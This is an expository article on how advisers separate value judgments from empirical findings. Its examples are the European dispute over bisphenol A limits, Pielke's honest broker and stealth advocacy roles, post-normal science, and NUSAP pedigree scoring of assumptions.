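# Separating value judgments from empirical findings in expert advice

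## What it means to separate values from findings

Expert advice is information and judgment that specialists give to a client, who is whoever has to make the decision, such as a minister, regulator, patient or donor. It usually mixes factual claims with value judgments about what matters, and the client often receives the mixture as a single finding. To separate the two, an adviser identifies the value judgments, states them openly and works out how far the conclusion depends on them. The problem arises wherever experts advise people who may not share their priorities, including in climate assessment, medicine, policing, charity evaluation and food safety.

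### One sentence about food packaging

Bisphenol A (BPA) is an industrial chemical in hard plastic bottles and the linings of food cans, and small amounts of it pass into food. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such packaging in the United States. According to the FDA's web page *Bisphenol A (BPA)* (2010, last updated November 2014), BPA "is safe at the current levels occurring in foods". A laboratory can supply only part of that conclusion, even though it reads like a laboratory result.

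The empirical part of advice on BPA is an estimate of how much people swallow and what that amount does in the body. FDA researchers gave pregnant rodents 100 to 1,000 times the dose that people get from food, and eight hours later they could not detect the active form of the chemical in the fetus. They also found that primates, including humans, break BPA down and excrete it much faster than rodents do. Better measurements could overturn either result.

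The verdict also depends on which effects count as harms. A chemical might lower an animal's weight, reduce its sperm count or shift the mix of its immune cells, and somebody has to decide which of these are harms and which are merely changes. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and in exchange for what, because toxicology cannot determine either. *On Acceptable Risk*, an article in EHS Today, quotes William Lowrance's book on acceptable risk, which argued that there are only degrees of safety because nothing is free of risk. The article also quotes a guide to standards that defines safety as reducing risk to a "tolerable level".

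An *empirical parameter* is a quantity in an analysis that evidence could in principle settle, however uncertain it is now, such as the average daily intake of BPA. A *value parameter* is a number, weight, threshold or definition that depends on what someone considers important, and that no observation could settle. Examples are the list of harms that count and the tolerated level. A *mixed claim*, such as "BPA is safe at current levels", is a statement that someone presents as a finding although its truth depends partly on a value judgment. A *conditional finding* is a result stated together with the choice of value parameters under which it holds.

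The philosopher Anna Alexandrova coined the term "mixed claim" in a narrower sense. *Can the science of well-being be objective?* defines a mixed claim as a hypothesis about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. One of her examples is "Living in East Saint Louis harms health". The wider sense also includes bare verdicts such as "safe" or "the risk is low".

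The limits that European agencies have proposed for BPA show how much these choices can matter. Since 2006 the agencies have proposed five different values for its tolerable daily intake, the amount that a person can take in every day without appreciable risk. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) reports a 250,000-fold difference between the 2006 limit and the final 2023 limit from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA's 2021 draft limit was even lower. The table leaves out the draft and compares the other four limits with one estimate of what European adults take in through food, 0.1 to 0.4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The figures in the last column come from simple division.

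| Agency and year | Effect behind the limit | Daily limit per kg of body weight | Adult intake as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2006 | Lower organ weight in rodents | 50 micrograms | 0.002 to 0.008 |
| EFSA, 2015 (provisional) | Kidney effects in mice | 4 micrograms | 0.025 to 0.1 |
| German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), 2023 | Lower sperm count in rats | 0.2 micrograms | 0.5 to 2 |
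| EFSA, 2023 | More Th17 immune cells in the spleens of mice | 0.2 nanograms | 500 to 2,000 |

The intake figures rest mainly on data from 2008 to 2012, and people probably take in less BPA now. But this uncertainty is far too small to explain why intake is above the lowest limit. The British government's committee on toxicity, COT, notes that average and heavy consumers in every age group exceed that limit by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000.

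New evidence explains part of the fall in EFSA's limits, since the agency did not have the immune-cell study when it set the first two. The 2023 limits from BfR and EFSA show the role of values more clearly. The two agencies had much the same literature but set limits a thousandfold apart, largely because they chose to guard against different effects. Stating those choices turns each agency's result into a conditional finding. If a lower sperm count in rats is the harm to prevent, and BfR's margin of safety is wide enough, adult intake ranges from half the limit to twice the limit. If a rise in Th17 cells counts as harm, and EFSA's margin is the right one, adult intake is at least 500 times the limit. One person could accept both of these statements, whereas "BPA is safe" and "BPA is unsafe" contradict each other.

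Some numbers that look purely technical also contain value parameters. In its 2023 opinion, *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health*, EFSA's panel started from a dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram and divided it by an "uncertainty factor" of 50 to reach the limit of 0.2. That 50 includes an extra factor of 2 for gaps in the data. The panel's experts had estimated how likely it was that the lowest dose with a relevant effect lay below any given level. At 4.1 nanograms, half the starting dose, they put the probability between 43 and 57 per cent, and the panel chose the factor of 2 on that basis. The probability is the experts' estimate of an empirical parameter, but the decision to accept roughly even odds is a value parameter. A panel that wanted to reduce the chance to one in twenty would have divided the same mouse data's starting dose by a larger number.

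### Why keep them apart

One reason to separate values from findings is that expertise does not entitle someone to make value judgments for others. Toxicologists know more than other people about what BPA does to mice, but they have no special standing to decide how much risk a family should bear for the convenience of tinned food. In a democracy, that choice belongs to the public or its representatives. American courts have enforced a version of this principle. In the 1980 benzene case, a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court read the Occupational Safety and Health Act as aimed at preventing "significant harm", not at guaranteeing absolute safety. The Secretary of Labor had relied on a special policy for carcinogens that required industry to prove that a safe level of exposure existed. The plurality held that he had exceeded his power because the agency first had to show that a significant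 risk was more likely than not. Further study of benzene would not have settled the dispute, which was over who sets the tolerated level and who carries the burden of proof.

Legislatures often leave value choices open by using words like "significant" without specifying a number, and agencies can't expect one soon. Experts will therefore keep making these choices by default. If they do so openly, an elected body can see the choices and change them, and it can no longer present its own choice as something the science required. *Research Implications of Science-Informed, Value-Based Decision Making* argues for the separation on grounds of accountability. It describes researchers as "guardians of uncertainty" who supply the best current probabilities for the relevant quantities, whether or not the research has reached certainty.

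Separating values from findings also lets experts learn what they disagree about. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie, in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* (1992), trace "wasted knowledge and unnecessary dispute" to the failure to keep fact and value apart. The BPA dispute is a fair test of the idea, because European agencies must publish a joint account of any such disagreement they cannot resolve. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) objected to EFSA's new limit, which was 20,000 times lower than the previous one, and the two agencies then published their account (EFSA and EMA, 2023). The first disagreement they list is over the definition of an adverse effect. BfR's first objection likewise concerned the choice of effect. It questioned whether the change in immune cells is adverse and whether it matters for humans.

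"Adverse" is itself a mixed term that covers questions of different types. One is whether BPA raises the number of Th17 cells. The study behind EFSA's limit reported a rise in female mice from about 1.2 per cent of the cells to about 2.1 per cent at the middle dose, but Leist and colleagues object that nobody has independently confirmed it. Another is whether the rise leads to inflammation or disease. They point to a large American research programme that used higher doses and saw no such effects. More experiments could answer both questions, and Leist and colleagues would like agencies to have the authority to commission them. This proposal is sensible but easy to miss while the argument is about whether BPA is "safe".

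Even a successful replication would not settle the matter, because the consequences of the rise could still be unknown. A regulator would then have to decide whether to treat an unexplained change in the immune system as a harm until someone shows that it is harmless, or to ignore it until someone shows that it is harmful. The commentary *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* defends EFSA's limit as what the weight of evidence supports, and welcomes the use of early biological markers of chronic disease to protect the public. Leist and colleagues want a plausible link between a marker and an adverse effect before anyone bases a limit on that marker. Both sides present their position as good science, but they disagree partly about the evidence and partly about which mistake they would rather make.

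Waiting for complete proof will not remove that choice. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, imagines an opponent of apple juice who argues before a "science court", a panel of judges for factual disputes, that drinking five gallons a year harms the human body. The juice's defenders would struggle to refute this because it is intrinsically hard to show that an effect does not exist, so somebody must decide when the search for one has gone on long enough.

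The last reason is more practical, which is that a client with other values can still use the analysis. According to an essay on the science of well-being at Ordinary Philosophy, the field's findings may not fit a reader who reasonably disagrees with the researchers about what makes a life good. Such a reader can substitute another measure of a good life if the researchers have kept theirs separate from their data, but can only accept or reject the verdict if that is all they have published. Similarly, the parent of a newborn may want a wider safety margin for BPA than a healthy adult does, and a regulator of medicines may tolerate more BPA from a package when the patient needs the medicine inside. All of them can work from the same intake figures and dose-response data.

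### What separation leaves in place

Separating values from findings means recording which parts of the advice are values and which are findings. It doesn't require science to be free of values, and an adviser who keeps this record can admit that both went into the work.

Values guide which questions researchers study. In May 2026 the FDA finalised a tool for deciding which food chemicals to assess first. The National Law Review's *FDA Releases Final Documents for Food Chemical Safety Post-Market Assessment Program* (2026) reports that a chemical scores highest if it may cause severe effects such as cancer, if people are eating more of it, if it could be in food for infants or other susceptible groups, and if new information could change earlier conclusions. Concern for infants is a widely shared value. Mondaq's *Rethinking The Pantry* points out that the FDA does not use the scores to decide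 whether a chemical is safe, so this concern affects the order of assessment but not the results. It still affects what people will know in ten years, because a chemical at the bottom of the list may go unstudied.

Alexandrova lists other ways values enter science, including the ethical rules for experiments on people and animals, and the choice between theories that fit the evidence equally well. Standards of proof are harder to separate from findings. Ashford's *Science and Values in the Regulatory Process* (1988) centers on what level of evidence should trigger regulation, and uses that question to explore why facts and values are hard to separate. Richard Rudner had argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid value judgments even when they merely accept a hypothesis, because they risk wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, which philosophers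 now call inductive risk. Some philosophers go further and hold that facts and values cannot be separated at all.

Other value judgments are harder to separate from findings because they are built into the concept being measured. One example is the claim that long commutes go with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotion, as satisfaction with life, or as flourishing, and choosing one means taking a view on what is good for people. The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could avoid this by *estimating* how far a person meets a standard without *appraising*, that is, without endorsing the standard. Such an estimate is very close to a conditional finding, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, people with long commutes have less of it."

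Alexandrova rejects the advice to rewrite all such claims in value-free form or expel them from science. She has a point, because someone who wonders whether a long commute is bad for her is not asking about questionnaire scores, and the scores help her only if she accepts what the questionnaire measures. Alexandrova's alternative rules are to identify the value presuppositions in methods and measures, check whether the result holds despite disagreement about them, and consult the relevant parties. But an adviser who follows these rules will do most of what separation requires, whether or not the adviser keeps the word "well-being".

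### The order of work

In practice, advisers separate values from findings in a series of steps, and the order matters because each step uses the result of the one before. They often have to return to an earlier step, for instance when a trial run of the analysis reveals a value judgment that nobody had noticed.

1. *Settle the adviser's role.* Adviser and client agree whether the adviser is there to lay out the options or to argue for one of them. Some bodies have no choice: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a mandate to inform policy without prescribing it.
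2. *Find the judgments.* The adviser goes through the analysis and marks each place where a competent person with other priorities would have chosen differently. For BPA the marks would fall on the word "adverse" and on the even odds behind EFSA's extra factor of 2.
3. *Write them as parameters.* Each judgment gets a name, a current setting and a range of alternatives. "Harm counted" might run from organ weight through sperm count to Th17 cells.
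4. *Decide whose values fill them.* The settings may come from a statute, a minister, a survey of the public or the client in person. The adviser's own preferences need a justification like anyone else's.
5. *Vary them.* The adviser runs the analysis again under other settings and looks for the point at which the conclusion changes. If it never changes, the dispute about values can wait.
6. *Handle what is left over.* Some judgments will not reduce to a number or a menu, such as the decision to study one chemical at a time when people swallow many together. The adviser describes these in words and explains which way they push the result.
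7. *Report.* The client receives conditional findings, with the settings in plain sight. For BPA that would mean something like the table above, plus a frank account of how weak the evidence on Th17 cells is. The FDA may soon have occasion to try it: in mid-2026 FDA was still reviewing a petition on whether the uses of BPA that it has authorised remain safe.

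## Choosing the adviser's role: honest broker or issue advocate

The best-known guide to choosing an adviser's role is *The Honest Broker* (2007) by Roger Pielke Jr., a scholar of science policy. The book describes four roles that an expert can play.

### Four roles and the two questions behind them

In Pielke's scheme, a *pure scientist* publishes findings and has no dealings with the decision-maker. A *science arbiter* answers the decision-maker's factual questions. An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the decision-maker's choice, often to one option. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* tries to widen the choice, or at least to make it clearer, and leaves the decision-maker to choose. Real advisers only approximate these types. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later series of online essays, Pielke even doubts that pure scientists exist, because whoever pays for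 research expects it to be relevant to something.

Pielke derives the roles by combining answers to two questions, as Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, explains in her review of his book for American Scientist (2008). The first question is how democracy works. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, interest groups compete and scientists join in like anyone else. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts clarify the options so that others can decide. The second question is how science bears on policy. In the *linear model*, knowledge has to come before action and sometimes compels a particular policy. In the *stakeholder model*, science for policy is not free of values, and its users' needs should influence how researchers produce it.

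Suppose a minister must decide whether to close an ageing nuclear reactor near a city. The table shows a sentence each adviser might say, with invented figures.

| Role | Democracy | Science in policy | What the adviser tells the minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Madison | Linear | "Years of neutron bombardment make the steel of a reactor vessel brittle." (The minister would have to find this in a journal.) |
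| Science arbiter | Schattschneider | Linear | "If the reactor runs for ten more years, we put the chance of serious core damage at 1 in 2,000." |
| Issue advocate | Madison | Stakeholder | "Close it, because I would rather pay more for electricity than run that risk near a city." |
| Honest broker | Schattschneider | Stakeholder | "You can close it now and burn more gas, run it for ten years at a risk of 1 in 2,000, or spend 800 million on a refit that halves the risk." |

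The arbiter's answer works because the minister asked about a probability. If the minister had asked whether the reactor is "safe", a careful arbiter would have needed to ask what level of risk the minister tolerates, since a plain yes or no would be a mixed claim.

### When each role fits

Pielke bases the choice of role on the decision at hand. If people broadly share the values at stake and the scientific uncertainty is manageable, he recommends the pure scientist or the arbiter. If values conflict or people contest the science, which he thinks is the case for most political issues, he recommends the issue advocate or the honest broker. The expert then chooses between those two by deciding whether to reduce or expand the client's options.

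Two imaginary cases show the extremes of how far information can settle a decision. In the first, fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming and must decide whether to shelter in the basement. They all want to live, so information about where and when the tornado will strike can settle the matter. In the second, the same fifty people must decide whether to permit abortion in their community, and no amount of new information would bring the two sides together. Pannell (2007), in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, adds that in the second case one side is likely to use any relevant fact to strengthen the position it already holds. He argues that scientists often treat climate change like the tornado case when it has more in common with the abortion case.

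Real decisions are harder to place. EFSA and BfR chose to guard against different effects of BPA, even though nobody wants poisoned food and the decision might therefore look like the tornado case. An adviser who assumes shared values won't look for such a disagreement. It helps to apply the test to each question within a decision rather than to the whole decision. The minister can send the probability of core damage to an arbiter, and ask a broker or an advocate about closing the reactor.

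Clients also have a say in which role the adviser takes. Pielke gives the example of a parent with a sick child. If the child is close to death, the parent may want the doctor to decide at once, but if several treatments have different outcomes, the same parent may want to hear about all of them.

Advisers can also drift between roles. Pannell, an economist, found, looking back on his policy work, that he had played all four roles, hardly aware that he was shifting between them. Public bodies can drift too. A guide for scientists from SCNAT, the Swiss Academy of Sciences, cites Switzerland's Covid-19 task force as an example of a science arbiter, whereas Pielke thinks that authoritative advisory bodies sometimes slid into advocacy during the pandemic.

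### Stealth issue advocacy

Pielke's fifth category is the *stealth issue advocate*, who narrows the client's choice while claiming only to report science. *When scientists politicize science* (Pielke, 2006) credits the term to Robert Lackey of the US Environmental Protection Agency. *The Brokers of Science in Environmental Policy* (Jurisdynamics, 2007) describes a second form of stealth advocacy, in which decision-makers use pure scientists as cover for a choice they made on other grounds.

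A stealth advocate might tell the minister, "The science shows that the reactor is unsafe and must close." The minister can't replace the adviser's tolerance for risk with another because the adviser never states it. Pielke (2010) also fears that people who notice the hidden value judgment will come to see scientific advice as mere politics. A later section describes experiments that test this claim.

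A reader can look for the unstated premise that connects the fact to the recommendation. Here it is something like "a 1 in 2,000 chance of core damage is too high", and an adviser who won't state or defend that premise is hiding it. The reader can also ask whether the adviser would change the recommendation if the facts came out the other way, and check who assembled the experts. In spring 2006 the free-market group Tech Central Station promoted several hurricane scientists in a press release, and Pielke noticed that all of them thought global warming played little discernible role in hurricanes. That summer an environmental group worked with scientists who all believed the opposite.

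Single words are weaker evidence. One response to Lackey defends a scientist who says that a huge clearcut would "degrade" a stream for salmon, arguing that conditions for the fish would get worse. That seems right, because "for salmon" states the standard, which makes the sentence a conditional finding. Without a stated standard, "degrade the stream" mixes a finding with a value judgment.

Pielke records a rare admission of stealth advocacy. In 2003 a journal published a paper arguing that the twentieth-century climate was not unusual for the past thousand years. Opponents of the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to limit greenhouse gases, called the paper "sound science", and supporters called it "junk science". The editor of a second journal, who had publicly opposed Kyoto, published another version of the paper and commented, "I'm following my political agenda—a bit, anyway". Readers of a scholarly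 journal normally assume that its editor chooses papers for their scientific merit.

Pielke's main example is more debatable. In *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems are less severe than environmental groups claim. Scientists attacked the book, mostly in the popular media, and some threatened its publisher with a boycott. The environmental scientist John Holdren called exposing its errors "not a political act but a scientific duty". Pielke points out that Lomborg and his critics largely agreed on climate science but disagreed about Kyoto, and that they agreed on forest policy despite disagreeing about the science. Winning the scientific argument would therefore not have settled the political one. Jasanoff replies that Holdren may have been defending the balanced deliberation of expert committees against one man's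 idiosyncratic views. Her defence applies to the scientists who listed errors, which is an arbiter's job, but it doesn't explain the threats against the publisher.

Many stealth advocates may not realise they are advocating. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, describes an experiment in which Mahoney asked specialists in behaviour modification to review a manuscript whose method was the same in every version but whose results differed. Reviewers rated the method more highly when the results supported their own views, and those who received unwelcome results were more likely to spot a typing error. An adviser's sincere denial of advocacy is therefore poor evidence of neutrality.

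### Objections to the honest broker

Reviewers disagreed about how useful the scheme is. Rosenberg's review in *Nature*, *Four ways to take the policy plunge*, recommended the book as the basis for a graduate seminar. Others doubted that anyone could follow the scheme.

Nobody can present every option, and choosing which ones to present already involves values. The climate scientist Simon Donner made this objection after a dispute with Pielke on Twitter about a newspaper article on hurricane damage. In *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement about climate change*, Donner says he called the article misleading, and Pielke cheerfully admitted leaving most aspects of storm preparation out of its 700 words. Donner thinks longer background material helps only a little, since the author still decides what goes into it and few people read it.

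Pielke requires brokers to commit to clarifying what the client could do, but not to list every option. He compares the broker to a travel website, which lists flights without telling anyone where to go. But the website still has to order the flights, and a client who cares about emissions may not want the cheapest first. Brokers can meet part of Donner's objection by publishing the rule they used to select and order the options, so that the client can ask for a different one.

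Brokerage may also be too much for one person. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (2008), Bruce Smith's review of Pielke's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls the honest broker "a unicorn" because everyone has institutional interests and prior values. Pielke accepts much of this. He writes that it is very hard for an individual to act as arbiter or broker in a political setting, and that committees do both jobs best. The US Office of Technology Assessment, discussed in a later section, was one attempt to build such a body.

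Kerry Emanuel, a hurricane expert at MIT, tried something similar on a small scale in 2006. He and nine colleagues from both sides of the hurricane debate signed a statement that the main hurricane problem facing the United States was the growing concentration of people and wealth on vulnerable coasts. Pielke praises them for it. Their statement is much less vulnerable to one person's bias than either group's press campaign, but calling the problem the "main" one still requires a judgment about which losses matter and over how many years. Smith's sharper point about committees was that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is already a broad one, yet Pielke accuses it of stealth advocacy.

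Other critics think Pielke is too suspicious of advocates. RealClimate's *Science is not value free* (2024) argues that scientists can openly combine what they know with what they consider important. It also warns that because every scientist has values, critics could use the charge of stealth advocacy to dismiss anything a scientist recommends. That danger is much smaller if critics have to point to a sentence that presents a value as a finding, rather than only show that the scientist has values.

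Pielke (2007) gives issue advocates "a noble role in any democracy" but complains that they crowd out honest brokers. MacCoun finds advocacy defensible within an openly adversarial system or an organisation that says it exists to advocate, but problematic when the audience has not agreed to those terms. Steneck, in guidelines that Curry (2013) reproduces, advises scientists who advocate to stay within their expertise, label personal opinions, avoid exaggeration and declare conflicts of interest.

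Open advocates can even make good brokers. At a conference in 2003, Smith asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they consulted most for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist, who would present the two sides fairly because a reputation for inaccuracy would be ruinous. Two answers at one conference are weak evidence, but they fit Pielke's remark that brokers are sometimes unnecessary, for instance when advocacy groups together cover all the options.

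Jasanoff makes the most theoretical objection, which concerns the linear model. Pielke rejects the model as a general account of science and policy, but Jasanoff thinks he misunderstands what is wrong with it. In her view, science can properly constrain policy. The problem, she thinks, is that scientists take for granted the values in their own methods. The factor of 50 in EFSA's limit for BPA contains such a value judgment, which a science arbiter could pass on without noticing. She adds that the border between tornado politics and abortion politics moves as knowledge grows. Her example is burning carbon, which was once a matter of lifestyle but which many people now see as harmful because of climate science. New facts can therefore change what a dispute is about, though deciding how much harm is too much still takes a value judgment.

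Jasanoff also denies that more options are always better. In 1984 Britain's Warnock report proposed a 14-day limit for research on human embryos, and she credits it with giving both scientists and the public a boundary they could accept. Pielke would class such a proposal as issue advocacy, which he allows but wants less of. Jasanoff would prefer experts to be brokers of *scientific* alternatives, who disclose the limits of their information and how uncertain they are. Pielke had anticipated some criticism from her field. In *The big picture, science, and democracy*, Pielke (2007) concedes that his arguments may be "old news" to scholars of science and society, and explains that he wrote for working scientists who had never encountered these arguments.

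In *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, Dotson (2022) objects that the broker still gives officials a list of options, as if the options existed before the politics began. He prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who openly serves one side but looks for solutions that opponents can accept. The phase-out of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, is a useful test because Pielke and Dotson both cite it to support their views. Pielke credits the scientists who invented substitutes while others argued about regulation. Dotson points out that Greenpeace, an advocacy group, hired engineers to develop a refrigerator without CFCs. If Dotson is right, an advocate widened the range of choice, which Pielke defines as the broker's role alone.

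### Pielke's view of climate assessment

In late 2024, Pielke applied these roles to the IPCC. He argued that a neutral IPCC would act as a science arbiter on empirical questions, such as how extreme weather has changed, and as an honest broker on policy. He judged that the working group on physical science largely met that standard in the areas he knows, but that the group on impacts and adaptation often slipped into open advocacy. He also thought a narrow set of experts had captured the group on cutting emissions.

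These verdicts are Pielke's own, and he is a party to the dispute. Kloor's *Roger Pielke Jr. on FiveThirtyEight and his Climate Critics* describes the backlash to an article in which Pielke denied that climate change was behind the rising cost of disasters. The evidence Pielke quotes against the IPCC also comes from a press release and a speech, not from the working groups' reports.

Jim Skea's speech to the 2024 climate conference in Baku shows how hard it is to tell the roles apart. Skea, the IPCC's chair, said that within energy "by far the largest potential lies with renewable energy, particularly wind and solar", and that countries could avoid some warming quickly by signing the Global Methane Pledge. Pielke calls this advocacy, but the first remark is a factual claim that an arbiter could defend, and the second describes the consequence of an option without saying that anyone should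 take it. Pielke's case depends on what Skea left out. A broker would have presented wind and solar alongside nuclear, geothermal, gas and carbon capture, and given the costs and obstacles of each.

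## Finding the value judgments in an analysis: checklists and pedigree scores

Pielke only had to read one speech to find what Skea had left out. A computer model is harder to check. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) warn in *Sensitivity auditing* that a model may contain dozens of assumptions and that its builders may have forgotten some of them. Several groups of researchers have developed ways to search for these assumptions.

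### Eight places to look

Value judgments tend to appear in the same parts of an analysis. Some of the examples below come from the fifth Dutch Environmental Outlook, a government forecast published in 2000. Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005) examined its assumptions in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*.

- *The outcome measured.* PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, measures skills that pupils need in modern "knowledge societies". Lo Piano and colleagues object that it treats education only as a means to economic growth.
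- *Its definition.* The European dispute over BPA turned partly on whether a rise in one type of immune cell counts as "adverse".
- *Who counts.* In past rounds of PISA, some countries lost more than 5 per cent of potential participants by excluding groups such as pupils with special educational needs and newly arrived immigrants.
- *How gains and losses add up.* Average exposure to a toxic substance can look acceptable while a susceptible group comes to harm, as Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, point out.
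- *The treatment of time.* The Outlook gave the change in the length of the growing season per decade. The total change from 1990 to 2050 would have been six times as large a number.
- *The baseline.* The Outlook assumed that governments would carry out every emission measure they had agreed by 2000 and adopt no new ones. A baseline with further measures would have made future pollution look less serious.
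- *The options compared.* The Outlook's forecasters had three economic scenarios to choose from and dropped one, called Divided Europe, after a few good years for the economy. A minister who worried most about bad years might have wanted to see it.
- *The standard of proof.* A regulator can treat an industrial process as safe until someone proves it dangerous, or the other way round.

Items on this list are rarely pure value judgments. The forecasters dropped Divided Europe partly because they thought it unlikely, and later events could show whether they were right. Their value judgment was that an unlikely future wasn't worth showing to the reader.

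### Post-normal science

Funtowicz and Ravetz coined the term *post-normal science* for work on problems where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". The name plays on "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions. One of their examples is preparing for a rise in sea level. Every link between emissions and flooding is uncertain, but rebuilding coastal cities takes so long that planners can't wait for all the facts. Funtowicz adds the Covid-19 pandemic as another example in *A quick guide to post-normal science* (2021).

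The 1993 article sorts problems by how uncertain the facts are and how much is at stake in the decision. If both are low, the problem is one for *applied science*, and standard routines are enough. Problems in the middle call for *professional consultancy*, in which a doctor or engineer uses personal judgment on behalf of a client. If either is high, the problem is post-normal. This test is looser than the famous phrase, which joins its four conditions with "and". The BPA dispute probably meets the looser test, because the agencies disagree about what to protect people from, but the decision is hardly as urgent as one in a pandemic.

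For post-normal problems, Funtowicz and Ravetz want to widen peer review into an *extended peer community*. Specialists in the same field would still check the work, along with everyone who has a stake in the issue, including residents, journalists and pressure groups. The newcomers could contribute local knowledge, informal surveys and leaked official documents. Funtowicz and Ravetz expect this to improve the science as well as make it more democratic, because people who live with a hazard know its symptoms and have the strongest reason to question official reassurance. They cite Lyme disease, where residents were the first to spot a pattern in vague symptoms.

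This could blur expertise, since the newcomers may lack theoretical knowledge and have interests of their own. Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases they don't notice. That is a good reason to hear both groups, but it doesn't make them interchangeable. The residents in the Lyme case noticed illness in their own community, which is very different from checking the equations in an air pollution model. Kloprogge and colleagues describe a sensible compromise, suggested at a workshop on waste incineration, of letting stakeholders choose an expert they trust to judge the technical questions for them.

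Funtowicz and Ravetz also claim that in post-normal science facts and values "cannot be realistically separated". If they are right, there is little point in searching for value judgments. They argue from cases like a development that would benefit people but wipe out a species, where there is no simple rule for weighing one against the other. But such cases only show that the value judgment is hard. A biologist can still estimate the chance of extinction without deciding what the species is worth. Their example of lead in petrol suggests that separation is possible. People agreed that the danger to health was unacceptable while the evidence was still inconclusive, so they settled the value question before the factual one.

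### NUSAP and the pedigree of a number

Funtowicz and Ravetz devised a practical tool for separating value judgments from findings in their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*. Scientists usually report a number with a margin of error, which shows how precise the number is but not whether it came from a careful experiment or a guess. The NUSAP notation adds that information. NUSAP is an acronym of five categories, which the table applies to the dose EFSA used to calculate its 2023 limit for BPA. The last two entries are illustrations and do not come from EFSA.

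| Category | What it records | EFSA's starting dose for BPA |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The number itself | 8.2 |
| Unit | What the number measures | Nanograms per kg of body weight a day |
| Spread | The margin of error | At least a factor of 2 downwards, since experts saw roughly even odds of a relevant effect below 4.1 |
| Assessment | A brief verdict on reliability, such as "conservative" or "optimistic" | "Contested" |
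| Pedigree | Scores for how people produced the number and how well founded it is | 1, 2, 1, 2 |

The *pedigree score* comes from a table called a pedigree matrix. Its columns stand for phases in the production or use of the information, and each column contains ranked descriptions, which Funtowicz calls modes. The columns vary with the kind of information. In the matrix for research results, from the 1990 book, scores run from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong).

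| Score | Theoretical structure | Data input | Peer acceptance | Colleague consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Definitions only | Guess by experts | None | Nobody has a view |
| 1 | Statistical processing | Calculated values | Low | Field still in its infancy |
| 2 | Computer model | Extrapolated values | Medium | Competing schools |
| 3 | Model based on theory | Historical or field data | High | Everyone agrees except rebels |
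| 4 | Established theory | Review | Total | Everyone agrees except cranks |

EFSA's starting dose might get 1 for theoretical structure, because the agency derived it statistically from data on mice, and 2 for data input, because it extrapolated from mice to people. Peer acceptance looks low, given the objections from BfR and the European Medicines Agency, so it gets 1. The field has competing schools, so it scores 2. The total is 6 out of 16, or an average of 1.5 out of 4. Someone who sides with EFSA's defenders could reasonably raise peer acceptance to 2 and the total to 7.

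A low score shows the client that the number is poorly supported, even if its margin of error is narrow. But it doesn't reveal EFSA's most important value judgment, which was to treat a rise in immune cells as a harm, because none of the four columns covers that choice.

### Scoring assumptions in the Dutch Environmental Outlook

Kloprogge and colleagues adapted the pedigree matrix to rate assumptions as well as numbers. They developed it for the Dutch government's environmental forecasts, which feed into national policy plans. Analysts produce these forecasts by linking computer models in a chain. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, explains in its guidance on the method that one model's output often doesn't fit the input the next one needs, so the analysts have to make assumptions to connect them.

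The method starts with a list of every assumption in the chain, including unstated ones. Participants then rank the assumptions by their influence on the final result. Ideally they would rerun the models with different assumptions, but this can mean building a new model, so they usually rely on expert judgment. They score the most influential assumptions on six criteria from 0 to 2, where a low score means more room for the analyst's values. They score influence separately, with 0 meaning that the assumption largely determines the final result. Finally, they plot each assumption's average score on the six criteria against its influence. Assumptions with low average scores and strong influence fall into a "danger zone" and count as weak links.

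Kloprogge and colleagues use "value-laden" more broadly than most people would. The term covers political preferences, but also the habits of a discipline, a liking for certain methods, and shortcuts taken for lack of time. Their method measures only how much room there is for these influences, because nobody can reconstruct everything that led an analyst to a choice.

They tested the method on two of the hundreds of indicators in the fifth Outlook: the change in the length of the growing season, and the number of deaths and emergency hospital admissions due to ozone pollution. In a four-hour workshop, eight people used a list of 23 assumptions to examine the growing season indicator, and five used a list of 24 to examine the ozone indicator. The table gives the ozone group's average scores for two assumptions.

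| Criterion | Meaning of 2 | Meaning of 0 | "Relative risk is the only source of uncertainty" | "Harm rises in a straight line with ozone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical limits (time, data, money) | Hardly affected the choice | Analyst would otherwise have made a totally different assumption | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Plausibility | Plausible | Fictive or speculative | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Room for choice | Hardly any alternatives | Ample alternatives | 0.0 | 0.2 |
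| Agreement among peers | Many would assume the same | Few would | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would assume the same | Few would | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Sensitivity to the analyst's views and interests | Hardly sensitive | Sensitive | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| *Average of the six* | | | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Influence on the result | Local only | Largely determines it | 0.2 | 0.6 |

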